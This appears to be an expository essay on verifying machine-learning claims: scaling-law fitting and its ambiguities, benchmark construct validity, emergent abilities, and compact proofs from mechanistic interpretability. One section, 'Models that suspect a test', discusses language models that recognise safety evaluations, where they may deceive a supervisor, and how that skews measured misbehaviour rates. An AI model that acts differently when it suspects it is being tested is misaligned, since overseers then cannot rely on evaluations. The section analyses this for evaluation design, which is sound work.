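*L* is the loss on held-out text, *N* the number of parameters and *D* the number of training tokens. *E* is the floor, the loss that would remain however large the model and dataset became, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The term *A*/*N*^α is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and *B*/*D*^β is the extra loss from limited data. *A* and *B* scale these terms, and the exponents α and β set how quickly they shrink as *N* and *D* grow. If α is 0.34, for example, using ten times as many parameters reduces *A*/*N*^α to a little less than half its value.

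A paper on scaling usually claims that certain runs ended with certain losses, that a particular curve fits those losses best, and that larger runs will fall on the same curve. Replaying the runs or checking a cryptographic proof can certify the losses. Anyone with the list of losses can recompute the fit if the paper specifies the formula, the measure of error and the search procedure. But the claim about larger runs is a prediction, which can't be certified until those runs are done.

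### Two curves through the same points

Let *x* be a model's size in units of the smallest model in the series, and leave out the data term. These two curves agree at both ends of a hundredfold range:

| Size *x* | 1.8 + 2.0*x*^(−0.30) | 1.6 + 2.2*x*^(−0.248) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.80 | 3.80 |
| 10 | 2.80 | 2.84 |
| 100 | 2.30 | 2.30 |
| 10,000 | 1.93 | 1.82 |
| No limit | 1.80 | 1.60 |

Suppose a group trains models of sizes 1, 10 and 100 and measures a loss of 2.82 for the middle one. Two fitted curves each miss that measurement by 0.02, which could easily be due to the random seed. At size 10,000 the curves differ by about 0.10, and the losses at which they level off differ by 0.2.

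Even gaps this small matter a great deal to someone deciding how large a model to train. On the second curve, a model about 16,000 times the size of the smallest reaches a loss of 1.8, whereas on the first curve no model of any size does. The group could distinguish between these two curves by training more models of size 10 with different seeds, but other pairs of curves would still fit all the measurements.

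### How large should a model be?

Training computation is roughly proportional to model size times the amount of data, so with a fixed amount of computation, a larger model must be trained on less data. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues concluded that the best model size grows in proportion to *C*^0.73, where *C* is the computation. Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400 models and concluded that the exponent is 0.50. With 100 times as much computation, the best model under Kaplan's rule is 29 times as large and trained on 3.5 times as much data, while under Hoffmann's both increase tenfold. Hoffmann and colleagues used their rule to train Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model that outperformed a model four times its size trained with about the same computation.

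Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, traced much of the disagreement to how Kaplan's team counted parameters. The team left out the *embedding table*, which turns each token into a list of numbers. This table holds a small share of a large model's parameters but most of a very small model's. When Pearce and Song simulated Hoffmann's study with Kaplan's way of counting and small scale, they got an exponent close to Kaplan's.

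Figures from Porian and colleagues in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024) show that Kaplan's count is 93.5% too low for a model with 5.2 million parameters but only 8.4% too low for one with 902 million. The larger model is about 174 times the size of the smaller one, but about 2,500 times on Kaplan's count. Porian and colleagues also blame optimizer settings that didn't suit every model size and a warm-up period (the opening stretch of training, when the learning rate is still rising) that was too long for small models.

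Certificates for all of Kaplan's runs and for the fit would have been valid. But the definition of model size and the training setup distorted the slope among small models, and researchers discovered this only by redoing the analysis with different choices.

### Refitting Chinchilla from a picture

Hoffmann and colleagues estimated the best balance of model size and data in three ways. Two gave about 20 training tokens per parameter, the ratio the team used for Chinchilla. The third, which fits the formula for *L*(*N*, *D*) to all the losses, gave about 70.

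Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues tried to repeat that fit in *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024). They read each model's size and computation from the position of a dot in a figure from the original paper, and its loss from the dot's colour. They recovered 240 usable runs this way, and their fit gave a noticeably different formula.

| Fit | *E* | *A* | α | *B* | β |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 1.6934 | 406.4 | 0.3392 | 410.7 | 0.2849 |
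| Besiroglu and colleagues | 1.8172 | 482.01 | 0.3478 | 2085.43 | 0.3658 |

The new formula suggests about 20 tokens per parameter, in line with the other two methods. Hoffmann's team had averaged the errors over all runs instead of summing them, so the search program stopped before it reached the best fit. A lead author of the original paper confirmed this. The same mistake produced a confidence interval of 0.454 to 0.455 for the exponent of the best model size. Besiroglu and colleagues calculate that an interval this narrow would have required about 600,000 runs. The published paper also rounded β to 0.28, which by itself changes the data term by about 13% at 100 billion tokens.

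For a model with a billion parameters and 20 billion training tokens, both formulas in the table give a loss of 2.53. For Chinchilla, with 1.4 trillion tokens, they give 1.92 and 1.97. Someone who checked them only against models of the smaller size would see no difference.

The fit should be the easiest part of a scaling claim for outsiders to check. Here, because they had no list of the losses, the check took two years and required reading the losses from a colour scale. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) nevertheless confirmed the recommended balance after testing how the original results respond to various changes in the analysis.

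### How many other curves fit as well?

Hoffmann's team made an identifiable mistake, but even careful researchers can reach different laws. In *(Mis)Fitting Scaling Laws*, a survey of fitting methods, Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer (2025) warn that the formula, the training setup and the search method can each change the fitted law and therefore a study's conclusions.

The usual search starts from many combinations of the five numbers *E*, *A*, *B*, α and β, improves each combination until small changes stop helping, and keeps the best. It doesn't show how much better the best possible curve would be. Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, designed a search that does:

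1. Divide the range of possible values into boxes.
2. For each box, calculate a lower limit on the error of every curve in it.
3. Discard any box whose limit is worse than the best curve found so far, and split the others into smaller boxes.
4. Stop when no remaining box can contain a curve that beats the best one by more than a chosen tolerance.

The final list of boxes could serve as a certificate for the fit. A checker would only have to recalculate each box's limits and confirm that the boxes cover the whole range. On four sets of published training runs, Mlodozeniec and Frei found that the usual method's error was 2% to 180% above the minimum.

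Other curves fit the same runs at least as well as the one the usual method finds. When extended to 300 times the computation of the largest run, these curves gave estimates of the computation needed to reach a given loss that differed by a factor of 14 to 146. Searching more thoroughly for the best fit narrows this range but doesn't always eliminate it. On a synthetic dataset, two curves with errors within 1% of the minimum still gave estimates that differed by a factor of about 75.

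Mlodozeniec and Frei therefore recommend reporting the whole range of predictions from curves that fit nearly as well as the best one. Their method certifies that range too, but the guarantee covers only curves that follow the chosen formula and keep its five parameters within the chosen limits. Real losses may not follow the formula.

A scaling law's close fit to its data is little evidence that it will predict accurately far outside the fitted range. *Skaling* (2026) compares Hoffmann's formula with a new one that combines features of Kaplan's and Hoffmann's. On a large set of runs called Farseer, Hoffmann's formula explains 99.5% of the variation in loss, yet its error is about three times as large far outside the fitted range as inside it. The new formula nearly halves the error inside the range, from 0.77 to 0.41, but far outside it the error falls only from 2.46 to 2.32. When both formulas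 were fitted to a smaller selection of runs, the new one's error far outside the range was 1.57, compared with 9.82 for Hoffmann's.

### The acceleration of 2026

In November 2026 OpenAI published the losses of its pretrained models since GPT-3.5, measured on held-out code from its own software. *Perplexity and Intelligence* gives a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and less than 0.8 for the newest models. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), a post from the evaluation organisation METR, fits two straight lines to the data. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast.

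Standard scaling laws suggest that progress slows as models grow. On the curve 1.8 + 2.0*x*^(−0.30), where *x* is model size, starting at *x* = 1 and making the model ten times larger lowers the loss by 1.0 the first time, then by 0.5, 0.25 and 0.13. If a company made its models ten times larger every year, each year's drop in loss would be about half the previous year's.

The acceleration doesn't refute such a law, because the law relates loss to size and data for one training method, not to time. Suppose a company trains models of size 100 for three years and then jumps to 10,000. Its loss stays at 2.30 and then drops by 0.38, all on the same curve. If the company instead finds a better training method, it moves to a lower curve with different constants. Either change would look like a sudden acceleration on a graph of loss against time. OpenAI's data contradict only the claim that the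 training method stayed the same while computation grew steadily.

OpenAI attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in computing, and less to AI automating its research. In *gw's Shortform*, a LessWrong post, gw (2026) gives a similar explanation and criticises METR for leaving it out. According to gw, OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research and spare computing capacity within a few months. That seems plausible, but outsiders would need each model's size, training data and computation to test it, and OpenAI's post doesn't give them.

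Some of the pattern could also come from the measurement. thezvi mentions in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and that the published losses may not correct for this. The loss is an average per token, so if the new tokens are longer, each one is harder to predict and the newer models look worse than they are. This could hide some progress before 2026, but it wouldn't explain the steep fall afterwards. Microsoft has since tested its MAI-2 Base on the same code with the same tokens and reported a loss of 0.819, so at least two companies now have comparable figures.

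Researchers often use *effective compute* so that a single curve still applies when training methods improve. Epoch AI explains in *the least understood driver of ai progress* that this is the actual computation multiplied by the gain in efficiency. If a new method needs a quarter of the computation to reach the same result, a run that uses it counts as four times its actual computation. Patel and Han (2026) measured such gains in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* by training small models with public datasets and methods from different years. Between 2019 and 2025, better data reduced the computation needed by a factor of 12, and better model designs and training methods reduced it by a factor of 3.7.

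Effective compute can make a scaling law impossible to test, because if a new model's loss falls below the curve, a defender can always say that efficiency improved more than expected. Ruling this out requires measuring the efficiency gain separately, and small experiments may give the wrong answer. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, points out that many new methods help little in small runs and much more in large ones. But in tests by Wen and colleagues, the advantage of new optimizers over AdamW shrank as models grew.

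### From loss to test scores

Most people care about what a model can do, so they need a second prediction, from loss to test scores. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study. They asked whether scores rose along a straight line once a standard transformation had been applied to the loss. This worked for 18 tasks, or 39%. On the other 28, scores fell as models improved, rose and fell, varied too much, showed no trend, or stayed flat and then jumped. (A different metric can sometimes remove such jumps.)

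The trend can also depend on which text researchers use to measure the loss. Lourie and colleagues compared models trained on two text collections, C4 and RedPajama, using a test of answering questions in conversation. When they measured loss on C4, the RedPajama models reached good scores sooner, but measuring loss on computer code reversed the order.

The same task can follow different trends in different laboratories. Of ten tasks that two research groups both tested, three showed clearly different patterns. On CommonsenseQA, scores followed a smooth curve in one group's experiments but rose and fell in the other's. The groups used different models, and their tests differed in details such as the number of answer choices.

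The 39% figure comes from one set of models and one simple kind of curve, so other experiments could give a higher or lower share. Loss is still informative, since models with the same loss tend to get similar scores even if they differ in size or amount of training data. But it reflects only pretraining. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), now Anthropic's chief science officer, agrees that loss can forecast a model's strength after pretraining but stresses that loss doesn't depend on the reinforcement learning that follows.

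Among OpenAI's models, a lower loss does not always come with a higher score on an index of general capability. According to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report on Kaplan's post, GPT-4o and o1 both have a loss of about 0.904 and o3 has 0.902, but they score 127, 142.5 and 149 on the index. GPT-4.5 has a clearly lower loss, 0.876, but scores 137, below o1 and o3.

### Forecasts as tests

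Researchers come closest to checking an extrapolation when they record a forecast before the larger run finishes. OpenAI did this for GPT-4. Shortly after training began, it predicted the final loss from a curve fitted to models that had used at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computation, and it later reported that the prediction was accurate. However, outsiders learned of the forecast and the result at the same time.

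A stricter version would have the group commit to its forecast before the large run. The group writes down its training method, the small runs' losses, the fitting program, the target model's size and data, and a range for the final loss, then publishes a cryptographic hash of this document. After the run, it reveals the document and proves the final loss. A program can then check that the document matches the hash, that the fitting program produces the forecast from the small runs' losses, and that the final loss falls within the range. As with preregistration, the group could still have made other forecasts or secretly finished the large run first.

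The forecast range has to be narrow enough to exclude some plausible outcomes. For a model of size 10,000, a forecast of 1.75 to 2.00 would be correct under either curve in the first table, while a forecast of 1.90 to 1.95 would be correct under only the first curve.

Even a successful forecast tests the curve at only one size. If the model of size 10,000 has a loss of 1.93, the second curve is wrong, but many other curves pass close to all the measurements and diverge at larger sizes. A failed forecast doesn't necessarily refute the curve either, because the group may have chosen a poor learning rate for the large run.

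Researchers can also test a scaling law without training a new model, by fitting a curve to the smaller models in an existing series and comparing its predictions with the measured losses of the largest ones. *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling* (2024) comes with losses and test scores for 485 published models, which makes many such tests possible. But researchers who already know the largest models' losses can keep trying formulas until one predicts them well, which they can't do for a model that nobody has trained yet.

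Forecasts about abilities are often too vague to test. In OpenAI's post, the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, predicts "further transformative capabilities" when the loss reaches about 0.68 to 0.70, but admits he does not know what they will be. It is hard to imagine a result that would clearly contradict this prediction. A useful forecast would name a test, a score and a loss in advance, and give evidence that scores on that test follow a predictable curve.

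## Whether a benchmark measures what it names

Even a perfect forecast of a test score is useful only if the score relates to something people care about, such as reasoning or safety. Psychologists faced this problem long before machine learning researchers did, because nobody can observe anxiety or intelligence directly either. The term *construct validity* comes from their work in the 1950s.

### A network of predictions

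*Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) uses the word *construct* for an attribute that people infer from test results but can't observe directly. In its main example, test scores have a correlation of 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed an exam. That correlation is enough for someone who only wants to predict sweating. But if someone says that the test measures proneness to anxiety, there are other possible explanations for the correlation. Perhaps the test measures academic ambition, and ambitious students sweat more when they fail.

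To choose between the explanations, researchers compare what else each one predicts. If the test measures anxiety, high scorers should seem tense to the people who live with them, and patients with an anxiety diagnosis should score higher than other patients. If it measures ambition, scores should be related to career plans. In the example, the scores correlate with ratings of tenseness and are highest among the anxious patients, but are almost unrelated to career plans, so anxiety is the better explanation.

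Cronbach and Meehl call the set of such predicted relationships a *nomological network*. When a prediction fails, the test may not measure the construct, the theory behind the prediction may be wrong, or the experiment may have been flawed, and the failure alone doesn't show which. Successful predictions increase confidence, but no number of them amounts to a proof. A theorem connects a certificate's witness to its claim, whereas a theory connects a benchmark score to the construct, and the same data that test the score also test that theory.

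One kind of support, *content* evidence, shows that the questions are a fair sample of the tasks the construct covers. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of AIME, a mathematics competition that bans calculators. Its problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a model could do well on it and still fail with larger numbers.

*Convergent* evidence shows that scores agree with other tests of the same construct, and *discriminant* evidence shows that they agree less with tests of other constructs. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) illustrates both with the mathematics benchmarks MATH and FrontierMath. A model that scores above average on one should also score above average on the other. But if MATH scores tracked scores on a geography trivia test just as closely, they would be evidence of general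 skill at benchmarks rather than mathematical ability.

Researchers can sometimes estimate limits on how much of the variation in a test's scores reflects what the test names. Suppose scores on a creativity test have a correlation of 0.40 with arithmetic knowledge. Squaring this gives 16%, the share of variation the two measures have in common. If creativity is independent of knowledge by definition, at least that 16% has nothing to do with creativity. A correlation of 0.60 with a laboratory task that does require creativity suggests that at least 36% is relevant, so creativity probably accounts for between 36% and 84% of the variation. A program can check the calculations, but not whether the laboratory task requires creativity.

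Few psychologists do the work needed to validate their measures. Schimmack argues in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology* that the validity of many popular measures is therefore unknown, and that even replicable results are uninformative without valid measures.

### What benchmark papers report

Bean and colleagues examined how well language-model benchmarks measure what they name. They started with 46,114 articles from six leading conferences and used a keyword search and a language model to narrow these down to 522. From these, 29 experts picked out the 445 that introduced a new or substantially changed benchmark. One expert answered a fixed list of questions about each article, and a second reviewer sorted the answers into categories. For 46 articles that two people reviewed, their agreement averaged 0.524 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, so the percentages the study reports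 depend somewhat on who reviewed which article.

| What the article did | Share of articles |
|---|---|
| Defined the concept it set out to measure | 78.2% |
| Chose at least some tasks strategically from a defined range | 55.2% |
| Gave evidence that the benchmark is valid | 53.4% |
| Compared it with benchmarks for similar concepts | 35.2% |
| Chose at least some tasks at random from a defined range | 17.1% |
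| Used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests | 16.0% |

Almost half of the definitions concern concepts whose meaning people dispute, such as harmlessness, so only about 41% of the articles have a widely accepted definition. The tasks in 12.3% of the articles came solely from easily available data. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks.

Bean and colleagues recommend that benchmark developers define the concept they want to measure, keep unrelated skills from affecting the score, choose representative tasks, state the limits of reused data, and prepare for leaked questions. They also recommend that developers use statistics to compare models, analyse the models' errors, and explain why the benchmark is a valid measure.

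Bean and colleagues examine GSM8K, a school arithmetic test whose developers describe it as useful for probing informal reasoning. A model also needs to read well and calculate correctly to answer its questions. They suggest letting the model answer with a mathematical expression that the scoring program evaluates, so that a slip in multiplication doesn't count as a failure of reasoning. They consider GSM8K generally valid as a test of school mathematics, but less clearly valid as a test of logical reasoning.

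A program could check some of this advice, such as whether an article reports error bars, but not whether a definition of reasoning is good.

### Estimating abilities from many scores

Kearns, who also worked on the review, tried to measure convergent and discriminant evidence statistically. The usual tool is a *latent factor model*,

*x* = *Lf* + *e*,

where *x* lists a model's scores on many tests, *f* lists its levels of a few hidden abilities, *L* records how strongly each test depends on each ability, and *e* contains errors specific to each test. If two tests measure the same ability, both should depend strongly on it, and tests of other abilities should depend on it less.

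Larger language models do better on nearly everything, so this analysis can mistake size for an ability. Kearns therefore let the hidden abilities depend on the number of parameters. He also replaced the straight line relating ability to score with an S-shaped curve, because scores on multiple-choice tests level off near the guessing rate and near 100%.

The data came from 4,395 models on a public leaderboard and 19 tasks from the BIG-Bench Hard collection, which range from counting objects to detecting sarcasm. The standard analysis found one dominant factor, which explained 72% of the tasks' shared variation. In Kearns's version, three factors explained 41%, 36% and 14%. The first was strongest on simple counting and parsing, the second on tasks such as sarcasm and causal judgement, and the third on keeping track of several steps.

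Kearns concludes that the dominant factor was a stand-in for size. His own comparison casts doubt on this, because a version with the S-shaped curve but no information about size produced nearly the same three factors, at 41%, 37% and 14%. The curve seems to have made most of the difference.

Valid estimates of ability should also help predict scores on new tasks. Kearns left out each task in turn, fitted its relationship to the estimated abilities using the lowest 80% of scores, and predicted the rest. The average squared error was 1.16, compared with 1.47 for an earlier method, but the difference wasn't statistically significant, and one task accounted for about 70% of it.

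Anyone can recompute these factors from the public scores, but somebody has to name them by looking at the tasks in each group and deciding what they have in common.

### Sudden jumps and the choice of metric

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability *emergent* if it appears only in larger models, so that nobody could predict it by extrapolating from smaller ones. Such abilities would worry safety researchers, since a dangerous one might appear without warning.

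*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argued that many of the sudden jumps in ability reported in larger models came from the scoring rule. Most of the tests that showed these jumps give credit only for a completely correct answer. If a model gets each digit of an *L*-digit answer right with probability *p*, and its mistakes are independent, it gets the whole answer right with probability *p*ᴸ. This stays close to zero until *p* is fairly high and then climbs steeply.

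Three-digit addition is a good example. The accuracy figures below come from *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, a survey of the debate by Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025). The last column gives the cube root of each accuracy figure, which is the share of correct digits if every answer has three digits.

| Parameters | Whole answer correct | Implied share of correct digits |
|---|---|---|
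| 6 billion | 1% | 22% |
| 13 billion | 8% | 43% |
| 175 billion | 80% | 93% |

Accuracy on whole answers rises by about 6 percentage points per doubling in size between the two smaller models, and by 19 points per doubling after that. The share of correct digits rises by 19 points per doubling and then by 13, so it doesn't accelerate. Small test sets exaggerate the acceleration in whole-answer accuracy. A model that gets 22% of digits right would get a five-digit answer right about once in 2,000 attempts, so it would probably score zero on a test with a few hundred problems.

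Schaeffer and colleagues checked this on real outputs from the GPT-3 family. When they counted how many changes it would take to correct each answer, performance on multiplication and addition improved smoothly with model size. When they kept the strict rule but added more test problems, even the smallest models did better than chance. Over 92% of the emergent abilities reported on the benchmark collection BIG-Bench appeared under two all-or-nothing scoring rules. Schaeffer and colleagues also created jumps deliberately, for example by giving an image classifier credit only if it labelled several images in a row correctly. They don't rule out that some emergent abilities are real.

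Wei replies in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities* that the strict rule is often the right one. Someone who asks for 15 + 23 wants 38, and partial credit for 37 is of little use. Berti and colleagues add that counting the edits needed to correct an answer is an odd way to measure arithmetic. The sum of 4237 and 5487 is 9724, and an answer of 2724 needs only one edit although it is off by 7,000.

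Some jumps also remain when the metric changes. Wei points to the task of converting text into phonetic symbols, where even the loss falls abruptly at a certain model size. Du and colleagues followed three models through training and scored them by the probability they gave to the right answer. On two exam-style benchmarks, performance still was near chance until the pretraining loss fell below a threshold. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) quotes their proposal to define emergent abilities by loss instead of size. According to *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025), the same series of models can show a jump or a steady rise depending on the random seeds.

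The two sides partly mean different things by "emergent". For an accountant, the ability to add does arrive suddenly, because a total with one wrong digit is useless. Whether anything changes suddenly inside the model is a separate question, and there the scoring rule explains many of the reported cases but not all. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) sets a stricter standard, which requires researchers to find a new mechanism inside the network and accepts no graph of scores as sufficient. A cryptographic proof could certify every answer and both ways of scoring them without settling the dispute, because both curves come from the same answers.

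### Models that suspect a test

Psychologists have long known that people answer personality tests differently depending on who will see the results. Cronbach and Meehl mention studies that compared people's scores under instructions to tell the truth and under instructions to impress an employer. If the instructions change the scores a lot, the scores are poor evidence of how someone typically behaves.

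Safety tests of language models have a similar weakness. A developer might place a model in a simulated company, give it a chance to deceive its supervisor, and count how often it does. If the model works out that the company isn't real, the count measures how the model behaves when it thinks it is in a test. Anthropic said in November 2026 that such suspicions make a model's real-world behaviour harder to predict from its test results.

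Suppose a model is tested on 1,000 scenarios and voices suspicion that it is being tested in 900 of them. It misbehaves in 9 of those 900 and in 10 of the other 100. The overall rate is 1.9%, but if real work seldom makes the model suspicious, the rate in use could be closer to 10%. It could also be much lower, because the scenarios that seemed most realistic may also have been the most tempting. The model may also have had suspicions that it didn't voice. If it had been suspicious in all 1,000 scenarios, the test would contain no direct evidence about how it behaves when it isn't suspicious.

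Suspicion doesn't always make a model behave better. A model that thinks nobody real is involved might take risks that it would otherwise avoid.

Researchers can test this by running each scenario twice, once with obvious signs that it's artificial and once with as few as possible, much as psychologists varied their instructions. A large difference in the results would show that the original score is a poor guide to ordinary behaviour. No difference would be reassuring only if the model didn't detect that the realistic versions were artificial too. Replaying the test or proving its score cryptographically wouldn't help, since the figure of 19 out of 1,000 is correct either way.

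### Defining the concept as the score

Defining reasoning as the score on a benchmark makes claims about reasoning easy to check. Some psychologists wanted to treat their own tests this way. Cronbach and Meehl quote Anne Anastasi, who called it "pure speculation" to claim that a test measures anything beyond its criterion, the specific outcome researchers use to validate it.

A benchmark measures what it names when the test is a sample of the job itself. If a company wants a model to sort invoices and tests it on a random selection of its own invoices, it does not also have to show that the test measures some broader ability.

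If reasoning were defined as whatever a benchmark measures, a model that had memorised leaked answers would count as reasoning perfectly. If method A led on one benchmark and method B on another, two groups could each claim that their method produces better reasoning without disagreeing, because they would mean different things by "reasoning". Nobody could discover that a benchmark was a bad test of reasoning, because it would be a good one by definition.

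Cronbach and Meehl use the history of temperature to show why a concept shouldn't be tied to its first measure. People originally judged temperature by touch, and they accepted the mercury thermometer because it roughly agreed with what they felt. It then turned out to give more regular results, such as nearly constant melting points for the same material, and physicists came to trust it more than touch. If people had defined temperature as how hot things feel, they would have had to call the thermometer wrong whenever the two disagreed.

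The definition also doesn't help someone who asks whether method A improves reasoning because they need a model for other work, such as checking contracts or finding faults in software. The benchmark includes neither task, so a claim about the score alone gives them no reason to expect better results on either.

A more careful proposal, which Cronbach and Meehl attribute to Spiker and McCandless, is to drop the concept and list what the score predicts. A developer could report, for example, that models with higher scores on the reasoning benchmark also find more faults in a particular set of programs. Other researchers could test each statement on new data, and a good list would be enough for many practical decisions. But the list covers only tasks that someone has already tried. To extend it to a new task, people need some idea of what the listed tasks have in common, which is the kind of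 concept the proposal was meant to drop.

### Claims that nothing could refute

Mossel (2026), in *The Refutability Gap*, argues that many claims about machine reasoning aren't scientific by Karl Popper's standard, which requires that evidence could show a claim to be false. Outsiders can't search most training data, so they can't tell whether a model's discovery was already there, perhaps in another language. Companies keep updating their models, which makes it impossible to repeat experiments on them. Researchers seldom publish their full conversations with a model, so readers can't tell how much of the reasoning came from the model. Researchers also seldom report failed attempts or estimate what they could have achieved without AI.

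Mossel wants researchers who make such claims to publish the training algorithm, the training data with a tool for searching it, the model, and every transcript.

The doubt about novelty is somewhat weaker now than when Mossel wrote in January 2026. That October, OpenAI's system refuted the hypothesis behind the attention theorems, and Lean confirmed the proof. It's hard to believe that a result which upset so much of the field was already in the training data without anyone noticing. But Lean can't show how much people helped a system, so the request for transcripts still makes sense.

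Mossel's conditions would make past results easier to reproduce, but a claim can be refutable without them. If a developer predicts that a fixed model will solve at least half of the problems that outsiders write next month, the outsiders can prove the developer wrong without seeing any training data. Full disclosure also wouldn't make "this model can reason" refutable as long as the claim's defenders can blame every failure on a bad prompt and its critics can attribute every success to memorization. Both sides would have to say in advance which results would count against them.

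They would also have to mean the same thing by "reason". Cronbach and Meehl describe two people who disagree about the word "aggressiveness". One means only open attacks on others, while the other also includes suppressed hostility. Evidence that a test measures aggressiveness in the broader sense will convince the second person that the test is valid and the first that it isn't.

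## Whether an explanation of a network is right

Two people can agree on every answer a model gives and still disagree about how it arrives at them. Researchers in *mechanistic interpretability* look inside the network to try to work out what each part computes and how the parts combine to produce an answer. The result is often a *circuit*, a subset of the network's units and connections, together with an account of what each part does.

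An explanation of a network includes a claim about its behaviour and a claim about its mechanism. Suppose a network receives four numbers and returns the largest. One explanation is that it compares the numbers in pairs and then compares the two winners. Another is that it picks out the largest number directly and copies it. Both predict the same answer for every input, so testing the network's answers cannot distinguish between them.

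### Turning an explanation into a proof

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 networks on this task, each with a different random seed. Each network was a one-layer transformer, a very small version of the type of network behind language models, and took four whole numbers from 0 to 63 as input. The networks' average accuracy was 99.92%.

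All the networks seemed to work the same way. A transformer's attention step gives each input number a share of influence over the output. In these networks, a number's share is about 3.4 times that of a number smaller by one, and the network then copies the numbers in proportion to their shares. If the input is 31, 30, 5 and 2, then 31 gets a share of about 77% and 30 gets nearly all the rest, so the output is 31.

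Gross and colleagues used this explanation to prove a lower limit on each network's accuracy. They wrote a program that computes a number from a network's weights and proved that, for any weights, this number never exceeds the network's true accuracy. A record of running the program on one network completes the proof for that network. If the explanation is wrong, the limit may be too low to be useful, but it still won't exceed the true accuracy.

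The simplest program tries all 64⁴ inputs, or about 16.8 million. This gives the exact accuracy and requires no understanding of the network.

A shorter proof uses the structure of attention. In the input 50, 7, 12, 30, each number adds a term for or against each possible wrong answer, and the sign of the total for a wrong answer shows whether the right answer beats it. Apart from small effects of order, the total for this input is the average of the totals for 50, 7, 7, 30 and 50, 12, 12, 30. If the network gets both of those right, it must get the original right too. The program therefore has to check only inputs with at most three different numbers, assuming the worst order for each.

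The shortest proofs use the whole explanation. Numbers well below the largest get almost no attention, so the program can treat them as a group and assume the worst case for that group. It then goes through pairs of numbers instead of triples.

| What the program checks | Operations (approximate) | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Every input | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Inputs with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
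| Pairs, with small numbers grouped | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, without one refinement | 2 million | 34.9% |

A quick way to bound the sum of two effects is to add their worst cases, but these may not be possible together. One may require the largest number to be 20, for example, while the other requires it to be 60. For the refinement in the last row, Gross and colleagues moved most of what depends on the largest number into one of the two effects, which made the worst cases more compatible.

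"Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability" tests 102 proof strategies, 100 of them variants of the shortest kind. It measures how much understanding a strategy uses by counting the numbers still needed to describe the network's behaviour after accepting the explanation. The count falls from about a billion for checking every input to about 16,000 and then 8,000 for the shorter proofs. Strategies that rely on attention following one simple pattern give tighter guarantees for networks that fit the pattern more closely. These results support a link between understanding and short proofs, but all the strategies concern one task and build on one explanation.

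The main obstacle was the small errors that the explanation leaves out. Suppose 100 such errors each shift a score by 1, up or down. If their directions are unrelated, the total shift is typically about 10, but a proof has to allow for 100 unless someone can show that the errors don't all go in the same direction. The attention pattern in these networks is a product of four matrices. When Gross and colleagues simplified each matrix separately, the worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual one, which made the guarantee worthless. They suspect that such errors often cancel for reasons that have no short explanation.

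### Proofs for other networks

Gross and colleagues' networks had no *MLP layers*, the layers of ReLU-like units that make up much of an ordinary transformer. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) examines such a layer in networks that add two numbers and return the remainder after division by 59. Earlier researchers had described the layer's inputs and outputs, but not how it computes one from the other. Yip and colleagues found that it estimates the area under a curve by adding up thin rectangles, one for each unit. This explanation let them put an upper bound on the layer's error without trying every pair of numbers.

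*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) used proofs to test rival explanations of networks that combine two reorderings of five objects into one. Two earlier teams had published conflicting accounts of how such networks work. When Wu and colleagues turned one of these accounts into a proof, the guaranteed accuracy was 0% for all 100 networks. A proof based on their own account guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of them, in about a third of the time it took to check every input.

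For about half the networks, the new account guaranteed nothing either. Wu and colleagues inspected these networks and found that many worked differently from how the account describes. But they caution that a low guarantee isn't strong evidence against an explanation, because the researchers who turned it into a proof may have been too pessimistic at some step.

Someone also has to write each of these proofs by hand. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) outlines a way to avoid this with a *crosscoder*, a second network that learns to describe the activity in many layers of the first as a combination of recurring patterns. One general method could then turn any crosscoder into a proof. For a 33-million-parameter language model that writes simple stories, this approach gives meaningful limits within single MLP layers, but none for the whole model.

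Even a successful proof certifies only a network's behaviour, for example that it answers at least 95% of inputs correctly. The proof doesn't establish that the network works as the explanation describes. A short proof that guarantees high accuracy is still good evidence for the explanation, because it's hard to see how a badly wrong explanation would let anyone skip checking so many cases.

### Changing the network to test an account

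For larger models, researchers test explanations by experiment. To test whether a circuit is responsible for some behaviour, they fix the value of every unit outside it, run the network, and see whether the answers stay the same. This is called *patching*. They can set the outside units to zero, to their average values, or to the values they had on another input.

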